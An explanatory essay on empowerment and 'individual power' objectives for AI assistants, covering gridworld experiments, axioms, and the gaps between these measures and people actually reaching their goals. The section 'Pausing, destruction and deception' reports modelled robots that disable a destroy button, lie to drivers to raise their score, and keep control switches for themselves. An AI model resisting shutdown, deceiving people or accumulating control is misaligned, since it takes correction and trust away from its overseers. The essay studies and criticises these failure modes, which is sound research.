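| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Pursues user's goal |
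|---|---:|---:|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The share is therefore 27 to 56 per cent for empowerment and 49 to 96 per cent for pursuing the goal. The differences between the two objectives are statistically significant only in the last two rows.

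These percentages count any loss, however small, so they don't measure how much the bystanders lost. An assistant that helped some bystanders and hurt others by chance, with no effect on average, would disempower about half of them under this definition. The 27 per cent is lower than that, and comparing it with the 96 per cent is more informative than either figure alone.

Yang and colleagues suggest why the goal-free objective did so much better than the goal-based one in this respect. An assistant that pursues the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, which it can remove by freezing her. The other assistant gains less by freezing her because it already assumes, when it calculates the user's empowerment, that she will move at random.

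The assistants did harm in different ways. One that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another used boxes to build a narrow passage and then stood in it. A third left the bystander trapped in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there and freeing the bystander would not have helped the user.

These experiments are mainly about whose empowerment counts, rather than which options are worth more. But both questions arise when the assistant stands on the goal. An empowerment score treats the goal as one cell among many, so the bystander's score drops only slightly if she can still reach the others, even though the goal is the only cell she wants.

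An obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of them and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander also got more reward, but the user got less. The sum gives the two people equal weight, and the researchers point out that their method provides no way to judge whether this is right. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them can do.

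### Is empowerment almost all we need?

The writer Jacob Cannell has made a much more ambitious case for goal-free assistance, arguing that empowerment is almost all an aligned AI needs. He starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that whatever people want in the long run, more knowledge, health, wealth and influence will usually help them get it. An AI that sought these things for itself would be dangerous. Cannell would keep the same kind of planning but have the AI seek them for us. The AI then wouldn't need a detailed model of human values, which would be hard to get right and would go out of date as our values changed.

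He also thinks human values are simpler than they look. On his account, evolution made us curious, playful and keen on status because these traits tended to give our ancestors more control over their surroundings. He sees sex as the main exception to this explanation. If he is right, an AI that empowered us would have little reason to take away our curiosity, play or status.

Critics replied in the comments that this confuses why we came to want something with what we want. Children play long before they could know that playing will make them more capable. People want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves, so an AI that valued fun only as a means to power would have a different goal from theirs. One critic added that the values furthest from empowerment determine whether the future is good.

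Cannell said that he had meant the evolutionary claim, and he accepted that empowerment can conflict with short-term pleasure. Suppose a woman is thinking of spending $100 on a good dinner. The money leaves more options open than the dinner does, so an AI that maximised her long-term empowerment would advise her to save it, and would give the same advice every day after that. Cannell proposes that the AI learn what people value in the short term and use empowerment for the long term.

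This is a large concession, because suffering is often short-term too. A patient who has an operation without an anaesthetic may end up with the same options as one who is given it, and her empowerment is higher during the operation because she is awake. If the AI has to learn separately that pain is bad and dinners are good, it still needs weights for how much things are worth, for a large part of life.

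People also sometimes close off options on purpose. Critics gave the examples of a tourist who goes down in a submarine and a protester who has herself tied to a tree, and cited the hovering lunar lander as evidence that the problem is real. Cannell replied that the game is too short to be strong evidence. If the spacecraft had limited fuel and the crew had years of work ahead of them, landing safely would also be the best way to keep options open. That is true, but it makes landing right only because of what the crew can do afterwards, when the players simply wanted to land.

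The disagreement was sharpest over a person who decides, after an extremely long life, that she wants to die. Cannell thinks any well-aligned AI would prevent this, and he counts it in empowerment's favour that an AI built to empower her would too. His critics object that she would have to overpower such an AI to get something she might validly want. On either view, the AI is not neutral, because it puts having options above what she has chosen to do with them.

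Another objection is to the measure itself. Imagine that an AI puts someone in front of a box that scrambles everything she does and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Her empowerment is enormous because different actions lead to different universes, but she doesn't know which action leads to which universe, so she can't bring about one she would like. Cannell's argument from instrumental convergence is about the power to get what we want, and channel capacity can be very high even when we don't have that power.

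## Can an AI objective count attainable goals without ranking them?

A person whose actions go through a scrambling box can have very high empowerment and still be unable to get anything she wants. One way to avoid this result is to list the goals she might have and measure how likely she is to reach each one if she tries. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build an objective for AI systems on this idea. They take inspiration from Sen's capability approach, but they count every goal on the list equally and don't ask which ones are worth having.

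Heitzig and Potham's AI system, which they call the robot, never tries to work out what anyone actually wants, because they think this would be unreliable. Instead, it needs a model of how the world works and a model of how a person would act *if* she had a given goal. Their working hypothesis is that this is enough to make the robot both safe and useful.

### Goals and the chance of reaching them

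A goal is a set of states of the world. "Be at the library", for example, is the set of all states in which the person is at the library. The goal family is the list of goals the person might hold. Heitzig and Potham require only that it has coverage, meaning that every possible state belongs to at least one goal. Some goals concern a sequence of events, such as eating an apple after finishing a coffee. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that these also fit the definition if each state's description includes what has already happened.

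For each goal *g*, the robot calculates an attainment probability, *C*, in the current state *s*:

1. If *s* belongs to *g*, the person has reached the goal and *C* = 1.
2. If *s* doesn't belong to *g* and nothing more can happen, *C* = 0.
3. Otherwise, *C(s, g) = γ × average of C(s′, g)* over the possible next states *s′*.

The average depends on how the person would act if she were pursuing *g* and on what the robot and other people would do. The discount factor *γ* is slightly below 1 because a goal may stop mattering to her before she reaches it.

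Suppose a woman can get to the library by taking a bus and then walking. She gets on the right bus 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise she arrives after closing time. If *γ* is 0.99, her attainment probability is 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.88 when she is at home and 0.99 once she is on the right bus. A robot that put clear signs on the buses, so that she never took the wrong one, would raise her probability at home to 0.98.

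Heitzig and Potham derive the general form of this rule from six axioms. For example, the axioms require that *C* depend only on how likely each course of events is, and that it be zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal. The axioms also allow more complicated rules, and the researchers say they chose the simplest.

### From probabilities to power

Individual power combines the attainment probabilities into one number:

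*I = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ*

The sum is over all goals in the family, and *ζ* (zeta) is a number greater than 1. This formula follows from seven axioms:

1. Only the attainment probabilities matter, not which goals they belong to. This is the neutrality axiom.
2. Raising any attainment probability raises power, and small changes don't cause jumps.
3. If a goal is equally attainable in two situations, it makes no difference to which of them gives more power.
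4. Adding a goal that the person can't reach changes nothing.
5. Shifting some probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power.
6. Multiplying all the probabilities by the same factor, as a delay does, never changes how situations rank.
7. If two parts of someone's life don't affect each other, and each of her goals combines a goal from one part with a goal from the other, her power is the sum of her power in the two parts.

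The first four axioms require power to depend on a sum with one term for each goal, where each term is the same function of that goal's attainment probability, *C*. The fifth requires this function to curve upwards, so that going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds more than going from 0.4 to 0.5. The sixth restricts the function to *C* raised to a power greater than 1, times a constant.

The logarithm comes from the seventh axiom. Leaving discounting aside, a person's chance of attaining both of two unconnected goals is the product of her chances of attaining each. The sum over all the combined goals is then the product of the sums for the two parts of her life, and taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum.

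Suppose a woman would certainly get to the cinema if she tried, would manage to visit her sister with probability 0.8, and would get to a clinic with probability 0.5. If *ζ* = 2, her individual power is

*I = log₂ (1 + 0.64 + 0.25) = log₂ 1.89 = 0.92 bits*

This is slightly less than the 1 bit she would have if she could reach only two goals, both with certainty. With *ζ* = 1 the result would be 1.20 bits, so unreliable options count for less when *ζ* is higher.

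Heitzig and Potham suggest *ζ* = 2 for reasons of symmetry. Suppose each of *k* possible outcomes is a goal. A person who can bring about whichever she likes has a power of log₂ *k*. If chance picks the outcome whatever she does, her power is (1 − *ζ*) log₂ *k*, which equals −log₂ *k* when *ζ* = 2. Complete control by chance is then as far below zero as complete control by the person is above it. (This example sets aside coverage, which rules out negative scores because the current state always belongs to some goal.) This symmetry isn't evidence of how much people dislike unreliable options.

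By the neutrality axiom, the woman's power would still be 0.92 bits if she were certain to reach the clinic and had only an even chance of reaching the cinema. The fifth axiom makes this worse, because her power would rise to 0.98 bits if the robot made the clinic harder to reach (0.4 instead of 0.5) and visits to her sister more reliable (0.9 instead of 0.8). Preferring a few reliable options to many unreliable ones is reasonable when the options matter equally. But the goals that are hardest for someone to reach are often those that disability or poverty has put out of reach, and Sen was most concerned about these.

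### Individual power and empowerment

Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as large as empowerment in the special case where the person makes a single choice, each possible outcome is a goal, *ζ* is 1, and she always takes the action most likely to achieve her goal.

The shuttle passenger fits this case, with four places to aim for and a 75 per cent chance of reaching the one she chose. Her empowerment was 0.79 bits, but her individual power is log₂ (4 × 0.75) = 1.58 bits, or 1.17 bits with *ζ* = 2. Her neighbour, with two certain options, has 1 bit on every measure. Individual power ranks the passenger above her neighbour, while empowerment ranks her below him. The rankings differ because individual power depends only on how often she gets where she wants to go, while empowerment is also lower when her destination is hard to predict.

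The inequality can fail if people make mistakes. Someone who presses the wrong side of a reliable two-way switch 20 per cent of the time still has 1 bit of empowerment, but her individual power with *ζ* = 1 is only log₂ (2 × 0.8) = 0.68 bits. Empowerment and Turner and colleagues' POWER do not account for such mistakes. Individual power uses a model of how the person really behaves, so a robot can increase it by making things easier to understand.

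For *ζ* above 1, Heitzig and Potham prove a similar inequality for a version of empowerment that subtracts a penalty for noise. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, later connected individual power to empowerment by a chain of bounds that includes goal revelation, the mutual information between a person's goal and what happens.

### Protecting the least powerful

A robot that serves many people has to combine their individual powers. Heitzig and Potham use

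*P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I)*

where the sum is over people and *ξ* (xi) sets how strongly the robot should favour those with little power. They again start from axioms. It must not matter who has which amount of power, adding an all-powerful person must change nothing, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must count as an improvement. Suppose *ξ* = 1, one person has 4 bits and another has 1. Moving a bit from the first to the second raises *P* from 0.83 to 1.42.

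The formula gives special protection to a person's last bit. If two people have 1 bit each and *ξ* = 1, taking away one person's bit lowers *P* however much power the other gains. In general, if *k* other people also have 1 bit each, no gains to them can outweigh the loss of one person's last bit when *k* is at most 2^*ξ* − 1. To protect one person against gains to a million others, *ξ* would have to be about 20.

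This resembles Nussbaum's threshold, but hers applies to a list of central capabilities, while a person's last bit could be the choice between two similar pairs of socks.

The robot adds up results over future times, giving extra weight to times when people have little power and to bad outcomes when the future is uncertain. It then chooses actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely. Heitzig and Potham don't want it to maximise the score, because the score will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power.

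### Menus, confirmations and commitments

Heitzig and Potham worked out what their objective would lead a robot to do in several toy models. In one, the robot decides how many options to offer someone who sometimes picks the wrong one. With *k* options, she picks the one she wants with probability

*e^β / (e^β + k − 1)*

where *β* measures how accurately she chooses. With *β* = 3, she is right 95 per cent of the time when there are two options. More options mean more goals she could attain but also more mistakes, and the best number is about

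*k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)*

For *β* = 3 and *ζ* = 2, this is about 19 options. The formula gives these results for three menus:

| Options offered | Chance she picks the one she wants | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |

A robot that maximised empowerment would keep adding options. Stopping at 19 is more sensible, but even then she gets the wrong thing nearly half the time. This may be fine for ice cream but not for medicines, where a wrong choice could kill her. The best number of options depends only on *β* and *ζ*, so the robot would offer a shorter list of medicines only if it predicted that people choose medicines *less* accurately, or that a mistake would reduce her power later.

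The robot would also sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a person wants it to do either A or B, and she gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time whenever it asks. If her answers disagree, they start again. With a discount factor of 0.99, her attainment probability is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks her to confirm once, and 0.958 if it asks twice, because of the delay. It would therefore ask once. (In an earlier version of this work, Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, calculated that it would ask twice, because they didn't discount the time taken by the final, successful round.)

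If the robot takes her future power into account, it has a further reason to wait before doing something irreversible, since she can still change her mind until it acts. It would be more careful about selling her house than about buying milk if the sale closed off more of her other goals, but the house's sentimental value would make no difference.

Another prediction is that the robot would make binding commitments. If it has two buttons that could each lead it to do either of two tasks, a person who knows nothing about them can only guess. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to the labels, she can get the task she wants without the robot having to find out which one that is. Heitzig and Potham prove that for a perfectly rational person whose goals don't concern the commitment itself, the robot loses nothing by committing in advance to what it would have done anyway, and usually gains.

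### Pausing, destruction and deception

Some predictions are less reassuring when the robot can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. Heitzig and Potham find that for most values in their model, the robot would allow a temporary pause but prevent its destruction, which would permanently deprive the person of its help. It might also disable the pause button if it expected her to use it often or assigned a very high value to its help.

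In the 2025 version's numerical example, the person has the equivalent of 100 certain goals with the robot's help, and being able to use a button adds one more. If she is 1 per cent likely to press each button at each step, the robot disables the destroy button no matter how well she would do without its help. If she is only 0.1 per cent likely to destroy the robot, it leaves that button working, provided she would still have at least about 92 goals on her own.

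Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that this is undesirable, because the robot resists only when, by its own measure, resisting increases people's power. But one reason to want a destroy button is that the robot's measurements might be wrong. In the model, the person presses the button at a fixed rate, so a press gives the robot no evidence that it is doing harm. The model also counts the ability to destroy the robot as one goal among about a hundred, although many people would consider it much more important than most of the others.

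The robot would be even stricter about self-harm. In another example from 2025, it can give a person a pill that would put her into a permanent coma. The pill adds an option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. For someone with the equivalent of 100 goals, the robot provides the pill only if her chance of taking it at each step is below roughly one in a million. This is an extreme case of the submarine tourist problem. Under the neutrality axiom, such a wish counts the same as any other goal, so many small losses elsewhere can outweigh it.

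The robot might also deceive people. Heitzig and Potham give an example that we can retell with two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge, each of whom only wants to get home on time. They have these chances of doing so:

| | Chance for the first driver | Chance for the second driver |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both hold back | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Only the first pushes ahead | 1 | 1/3 |
| Only the second pushes ahead | 1/3 | 1 |
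| Both push ahead | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Each driver does better by holding back if they expect the other to push ahead, and by pushing ahead if they expect the other to hold back. If both have correct expectations, one pushes ahead and the other holds back. But if the robot falsely convinces each driver that the other will push ahead, both hold back, and each has a 3/4 chance of getting home on time. With *ζ* = 2 and *ξ* = 1, this lie raises the robot's score, *P*, from −3.3 to −1.8.

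Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for the difference between how people expect others to behave and how the robot's model predicts they will. This might work, but the penalty has to come from outside the measure of power, which covers only what Sen calls the opportunity aspect of freedom. The lie does improve people's opportunities, but the way the robot improves them is wrong.

A robot whose only objective is to increase people's power might gain more power than they do. Heitzig and Potham imagine it opening a series of boxes of switches, each of which controls some aspect of the world. Most of the switches have labels that only the robot can read. It gives people the switches they can read and keeps the rest, because handing over switches they can't use would delay opening the next box. It ends up controlling more of the world than they do. At first it has no reason to use the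 switches it kept, but it would use them if the next box opened only after someone had flipped them all.

### A locked door

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in one simulated world, a small grid with a robot and a person. The person wanted to reach a green square but couldn't open the locked door in the way. The robot didn't know this, and its goal family contained every open cell.

In the first phase of training, the robot learned how the person would behave given each possible goal. In the second, it used this model to estimate how likely she was to attain each goal, and learned to choose actions that gave her more power over time. In all five training runs, each started from different random numbers, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of her way.

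The experiment shows that the objective can produce several steps of useful help without a reward for any particular goal. But it is a very easy test of neutrality, because no cell was bad for the person and the cell she wanted was on the list. Opening the door also lets her reach more cells, so an assistant that only counted reachable cells would also have had a reason to open it. With only one person, the experiment couldn't test the protection for people with little power. It also had no other assistant for comparison and no buttons for pausing or destroying the robot.

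### What remains of Sen's idea

Individual power captures the idea of real freedom well. A woman who can't get to a polling station has an attainment probability of about zero for voting, whatever the law permits. Conversion factors enter through the models of the world and of her behaviour. The measure also distinguishes fasting from starving. Because a goal can be any set of states, the family of goals can include aims beyond her own wellbeing, which makes individual power closer to agency freedom than to wellbeing freedom.

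The objective counts whole combinations of functionings, as Sen does, only if the designer includes them in the goal family. Ana could ride her bicycle or be well nourished, but not both. If the family contains only the goals "mobile" and "well nourished", she has 1 bit of individual power, ignoring discounting. A free bus that lets her be both doesn't increase her power. If we add "mobile and well nourished" as a third goal, the bus raises her power to 1.58 bits.

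But because the three goals now overlap, she can attain them all without having any choice. Suppose the town feeds her well and makes her ride the bus every day, and she has no say in it. She attains all three goals with certainty, so her power is still 1.58 bits. As Keleher objected to Sen, getting what you want isn't the same as exercising agency.

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham suggested a family of goals in which every course of events fulfils exactly one goal. This solves the problem, because Ana's compulsory bus rides would fulfil one goal and give her 0 bits. With a voluntary bus service, she would have three possible lives and 1.58 bits. However, being mobile and only moderately nourished would count as much as being mobile and well nourished.

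The choice of goal family also in effect ranks goals, even though the formula treats them equally. Suppose the family contains sixteen arrangements of a woman's kitchen and one goal of going outside, all of which she can certainly attain. Losing the ability to go outside would lower her measure by only 0.09 bits, and the robot could more than make up for it by adding two more kitchen arrangements. Heitzig and Potham recognise that a family can distort the measure by dividing some goals more finely than others, or by making some much broader. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot could game the choice of goal family.

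One possible solution is to make every state its own goal, so that nobody has to draw up a separate list. With a suitable model of the person's behaviour, this also saves computation, because the robot can calculate power directly from the states that might come next:

*2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ × Σ Pr(s′)^ζ × 2^I(s′)*

Here *Pr(s′)* is the probability that she reaches *s′* next if she tries. But as with empowerment, the ranking then depends on how finely the robot's model divides up the world, and equally attainable good and bad states count the same if they leave her with the same future options.

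The neutrality axiom therefore removes Sen's "reason to value". This omission matters less when bad things also reduce people's options. Malaria, for example, makes many goals harder to attain, so wiping it out would probably raise people's power. The omission matters more for something like pain, which can be bad without reducing people's options.

Heitzig and Potham have a practical reason for leaving worth out of the objective. A robot that judged which freedoms are valuable would need a much deeper understanding of what things mean to people, and they note that compiling a list of fundamental capabilities is difficult. They hope to derive the goal family from what language models have learned about people's goals in general. If that works, the family would exclude many things that nobody wants, so it would reflect some human judgements about worth, but every goal in it would count equally.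 The formula could also weight goals unequally. The researchers suggest learning the weights from a person's behaviour, which would make the robot more like the assistant in an assistance game.

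## When does more empowerment leave people less able to reach their goals?

An assistant can raise someone's empowerment and still leave her less able to reach her goals if it gives her influence over things she doesn't care about while reducing her influence over things she does. She can also have plenty of influence but be wrong about which action leads to which result. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct an example of each problem. They also prove that someone who can reliably reach any of many separate goals must have high empowerment.

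Their proof relies on goal revelation, which measures how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens.

### Guessing a goal from the result

Suppose a woman takes a lift to either the café or the library. The lift works 90 per cent of the time and otherwise doesn't move. An observer thinks the two goals equally likely and sees only where she ends up, so he starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If the lift works, he learns her goal. If it fails, he learns nothing and the whole bit remains. On average 0.1 bits remain, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. In general,

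*goal revelation = I(G; events) = H(G) − H(G | events)*

where *G* is the person's goal, treated as unknown, and the events are the states she passes through over a fixed number of steps. With *N* equally likely goals, goal revelation can't exceed log₂ *N*, however rich her surroundings are. It is zero if she would do the same thing whatever her goal was.

We can't calculate goal revelation from a single trip, because it depends on what would have happened if the passenger had wanted something else. If she wanted to go to the library and the lift took her there, it might have gone there whatever she wanted.

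Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

*floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment*

The floor is a number computed from individual power. It comes from a simple way of guessing the woman's goal, which is to look at which goal she reached and assume that she wanted it. This guess is right at least as often as she succeeds. Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, then limits how uncertain the observer can still be. If the guess is wrong with probability *e*, he needs at most *h(e)* bits to find out whether it is wrong and, when it is, at most log₂(*N* − 1) bits to find out which other goal she had. The floor is therefore

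*B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)*, with *e = 1 − 2^I / N*

where *I* is individual power. With *ζ* = 1, 2^*I* / *N* is her average success rate. If *e* is higher than the error rate of a random guess, the floor is zero.

For the lift, *e* is 0.1 and the lower bound is 0.53 bits. This is well below the true 0.9 bits because a success rate doesn't show what happens when the lift fails. If the lift sometimes took her silently to the wrong floor, goal revelation would be exactly 0.53 bits, the same as the capacity of the lamp with the silent fault. With *ζ* = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham suggest, the lower bound drops to 0.30 bits.

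Goal revelation can't exceed directed information because a person's goal affects the world only through her actions. The lift responds to the button she presses, not to what she wants, so anything the events reveal about her goal must have come through the button. Directed information can be higher because some of what people do doesn't depend on their goals. If she tosses a coin to choose between the lift and the stairs, the choice affects what happens but reveals nothing about where she is going.

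The proof uses directed information, not mutual information, because people also react to events, like the drivers who brake at a red light.

The last inequality holds because closed-loop empowerment is defined as the maximum directed information that any way of behaving could produce, and her actual behaviour is one of those ways.

The guaranteed minimum for a person's empowerment rises with her individual power and reaches log₂ *N* when she can reach each goal with certainty. A robot that raises her individual power therefore also raises this minimum.

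This guarantee requires goals that exclude one another. Ana's three goals overlapped, so she had 1.58 bits of individual power even when her bus rides were compulsory. Her goal revelation was zero because an observer would learn nothing about which goal she was pursuing. In this case, goal revelation reflects a lack of choice that individual power does not. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make goals exclusive by counting only the one a person reaches first. Oddly, someone who stops at the café on her way to the library then counts as having failed to reach the library.

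### Seven useless switches

A woman is in a hall with four rooms off it, and she wants to be in one of them. The wall has seven switches for lamps that nobody cares about. A robot can make either the doors or the switches work, but not both. She has three steps, and at each one she can try a door, flip a switch or wait.

If the switches work, she has eight distinguishable options at each step, since she can flip one of the seven or leave them all alone. Over three steps, this gives 8³ = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment. If the doors work, she can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, after which she stays there, or she can wait in the hall throughout. That gives only 13 possible sequences, or 3.70 bits.

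| | Switches work | Doors work |
|---|---:|---:|
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Directed information | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of reaching her goal | 0% | 100% |

A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore shut her out of every room she might want to enter. When the switches work, the directed information is zero because she keeps trying a door that won't open.

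The result would hold with only two switches, which would give her 4.75 bits. It also holds if we count only final states, as Klyubin and colleagues did, instead of whole sequences. She can then reach 64 arrangements of the switches (6 bits) but only five places (2.32 bits). The gap grows with more steps, and over ten steps the switches score 30 bits and the doors 5.36.

An assistant will rarely face such a stark choice, but the imbalance behind it is common. Most of what anyone could change about the world makes no difference to any goal they have. For example, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that we care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust is. A measure that counts every possible change will therefore mostly count changes that don't matter to anyone's goals.

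Extra routes to a place can, like the switches, raise empowerment without helping a person reach her goal. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial agent that learns many distinguishable routes to the same place. It gets the highest possible score for the variety of its routes, but this doesn't help if its task is to end up somewhere else. An assistant that opened ten more routes to the library would likewise raise a woman's empowerment over whole sequences, even if she only wanted to go to the café.

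*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by Myers and colleagues, has a theorem linking effective empowerment to reward. The theorem doesn't rule this problem out, because its neutrality assumption would make an arrangement of lamps as likely to matter to her as a room.

Their objective might still choose correctly, because someone who only tries the doors has no effective empowerment when the switches work and the doors don't. An assistant that served her on many days, with a different goal each time, would find she had more influence when the doors worked. But if she were stuck in the hall, she might start flipping switches out of boredom. If she flipped them at random, she would have up to 3 bits of influence at every step, and the assistant would have a reason to keep her there.

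Individual power avoids the mistake only because whoever chose the goals included the rooms and left out the lamps as irrelevant. If we instead make every state its own goal, as Heitzig and Potham suggested, and ignore discounting, she can attain 64 goals with the switches and five with the doors. Individual power is then also higher with the switches, at 6 bits compared with 2.32.

### Swapped buttons

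Now suppose someone rewires the lift so that the café button takes the woman to the library and the library button takes her to the café. She doesn't know this and presses the same buttons as before. Her success rate falls from 90 per cent to zero, but an observer who knows about the swap can still work out her goal from where she ends up. Goal revelation and her empowerment therefore both stay at 0.9 bits. The floor falls from 0.53 bits to zero because it depends on whether she reaches the goal she was pursuing.

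Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of goals and any way of mixing them up. If each goal now gets the result that used to belong to another, goal revelation stays the same, but the probability of attaining each goal falls to zero, provided that people never previously reached one goal by accident while pursuing another. An assistant that maximised goal revelation would therefore have no reason to fix the lift.

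The example assumes that the woman doesn't adapt, but she could notice the problem on her first trip and press the other button next time. The assumption is reasonable for decisions people make once, such as choosing a pension on a badly designed form, but less so for anything they use every day.

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, had already noticed the problem with keyboards. If we shuffle the keys, each one still produces exactly one letter, so key presses have as much influence on the screen as before, but typing becomes much harder. To deal with this, they assumed that people give more erratic commands when an interface confuses them, and scored each interface by

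*I(command; state before and state after)*

This score is high when commands affect what happens next and also follow consistently from what the person sees.

Twelve people tested it by moving a cursor to a target with a mouse whose direction was rotated by some angle. The software searched for the angle with the highest score, without knowing where the targets were. Within half an hour, people did much better than with random rotations, and the score closely tracked how near they stayed to their targets (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the search tended to settle on one of two angles, so that the cursor moved either with the mouse or in exactly the opposite direction. The inversion did little harm because people can get used to it, but it is the same kind of swap as in the lift, and the score was not a reliable way to distinguish it from the normal arrangement.

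Reddy and colleagues also applied their score to over 540,000 time steps of data from earlier studies, in which people typed with their eyes, controlled simulated robot arms or played Lunar Lander. The average rank correlation between the score and people's success was a moderate 0.43. In one set of Lunar Lander games, the correlation was negative when they measured each command's effect on the next moment. A copilot was preventing crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands. This reduced her immediate influence but gave her more influence over how the game ended. The correlation became positive when they measured the effect on the end of the game. A designer therefore has to know how far ahead people want their commands to matter.

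We can infer success from goal revelation if we rule out swaps. Modirshanechi and colleagues call an agent consistent if it is at least as likely to reach each goal when aiming for it as when aiming for any other. They prove that if every state is a goal and the agent is consistent, high goal revelation guarantees a high success rate. With two goals and no other possible outcomes, for example, 0.9 bits would mean a success rate of at least 95 per cent. The woman in the rewired lift isn't consistent, because she gets to the library only when she is trying to get to the café. To use this guarantee, an assistant would have to know that a person's actions suit her goals, which requires a model of how she would pursue each one.

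Calculating individual power also requires such a model. If an assistant models the woman as knowing about the rewiring, it will calculate that she succeeds 90 per cent of the time, when in fact she always fails. The chain of inequalities would then hold only for the modelled woman.

### How often do the measures disagree?

The switches and the lift are extreme cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In each state, a person had eight actions, and each action led to one of five outcomes with randomly chosen probabilities. Every outcome was a possible goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve her goal.

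The chain held in all 50,000 states, as it had to. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. Average individual power was 1.228 bits, more than twice the average empowerment. The chain allows this because it puts only the floor, not individual power itself, below empowerment.

With five goals, goal revelation could have reached 2.32 bits. Most of the shortfall (1.69 bits) arose because the actions had unreliable results. Another 0.14 bits arose because two or more goals had the same best action in a third of the states. For example, someone watching a woman buy flour can't tell whether she wants bread or cake, even if the shop reliably sells her the flour.

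The researchers then ranked the 50 states in each environment by each measure. They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders.

| Measures compared | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order | Same best state |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 88% | 57.8% |
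| Goal revelation and floor | 0.62 | 81% | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and floor | 0.58 | 79% | not reported |

The floor rises with individual power, so it ranks states in the same order as individual power does. The last row therefore also compares empowerment with individual power, and these two measures rank one in five pairs of states differently.

The two rankings agreed on the best state about half the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this to a coin flip, but two unrelated rankings of 50 states would agree on the best one only 2 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements were between states near the top. On average, the state with the highest floor had more goal revelation than 96 per cent of the states in its environment.

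But the simulation leaves out both problems that make empowerment misleading. Every outcome was a goal, so there was nothing like the useless switches, and the person always knew which action suited her goal, so nothing was swapped. Even so, the rankings agreed less as the environments grew, with the correlation between empowerment and goal revelation falling from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Real life has far more outcomes and actions than that, and most of its outcomes are nobody's goal.

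### Watching for lost influence

A company that runs an assistant might want to know whether its users are losing influence over what happens. It can't compute individual power from its logs, because individual power depends on how people would fare with goals they never pursued. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive another floor for goal revelation from two averages that logs can contain:

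- *P* is the share of interactions in which people achieve the goal they were pursuing.
- *K* is the average number of goals on the list that an interaction achieves, whether or not anyone was pursuing them.

If there are *N* goals on the list, *Q = K / N* is the probability that an interaction achieves a goal picked at random. They prove that

*goal revelation ≥ P log₂(P / Q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P) / (1 − Q))*

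The right-hand side measures how far people's success rate is from chance. Goals can overlap here. In Ana's case, every goal comes true whatever she wants, so *P* and *Q* are both 1 and the floor is zero, as it should be.

Suppose a list has eight goals and an average interaction achieves two of them, so that *Q* is 25 per cent. The floor then depends on the success rate as follows:

| Success rate | Floor |
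|---:|---:|
| 90% | 1.37 bits |
| 50% | 0.21 bits |
| 25% | 0 bits |
| 0% | 0.42 bits |

The last row is correct, though it looks wrong. If people never get what they want, the results still carry information about what they wanted, as in the rewired lift. Anyone using this floor as an alarm would need to check that the success rate is above chance, and might reasonably focus more on the success rate itself.

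To calculate *P*, the company also has to know which goal each person was pursuing. This brings back the guessing that empowerment was meant to avoid. A wrong guess does less damage in a monitor, where it makes a statistic less accurate, than in an assistant, where it affects someone directly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn against training an assistant to raise the floor, because a measurement becomes unreliable when a system is rewarded for improving it.

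The formula assumes that all goals are equally common. Suppose an assistant persuaded everyone to want the same one of the eight goals, and always delivered only that goal. *P* would be 100 per cent and *Q* 12.5 per cent, so the formula would give 3 bits, the maximum. But true goal revelation would be zero, because everyone would have the same goal, leaving nothing to learn.

This is a general weakness of measures that take people's goals as given. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that human goals are under-determined and easy to manipulate, and that it is very hard to draw a principled line between advice and manipulation. Measuring how often people reach their goals doesn't distinguish the two, because people may get what they now want after either one.

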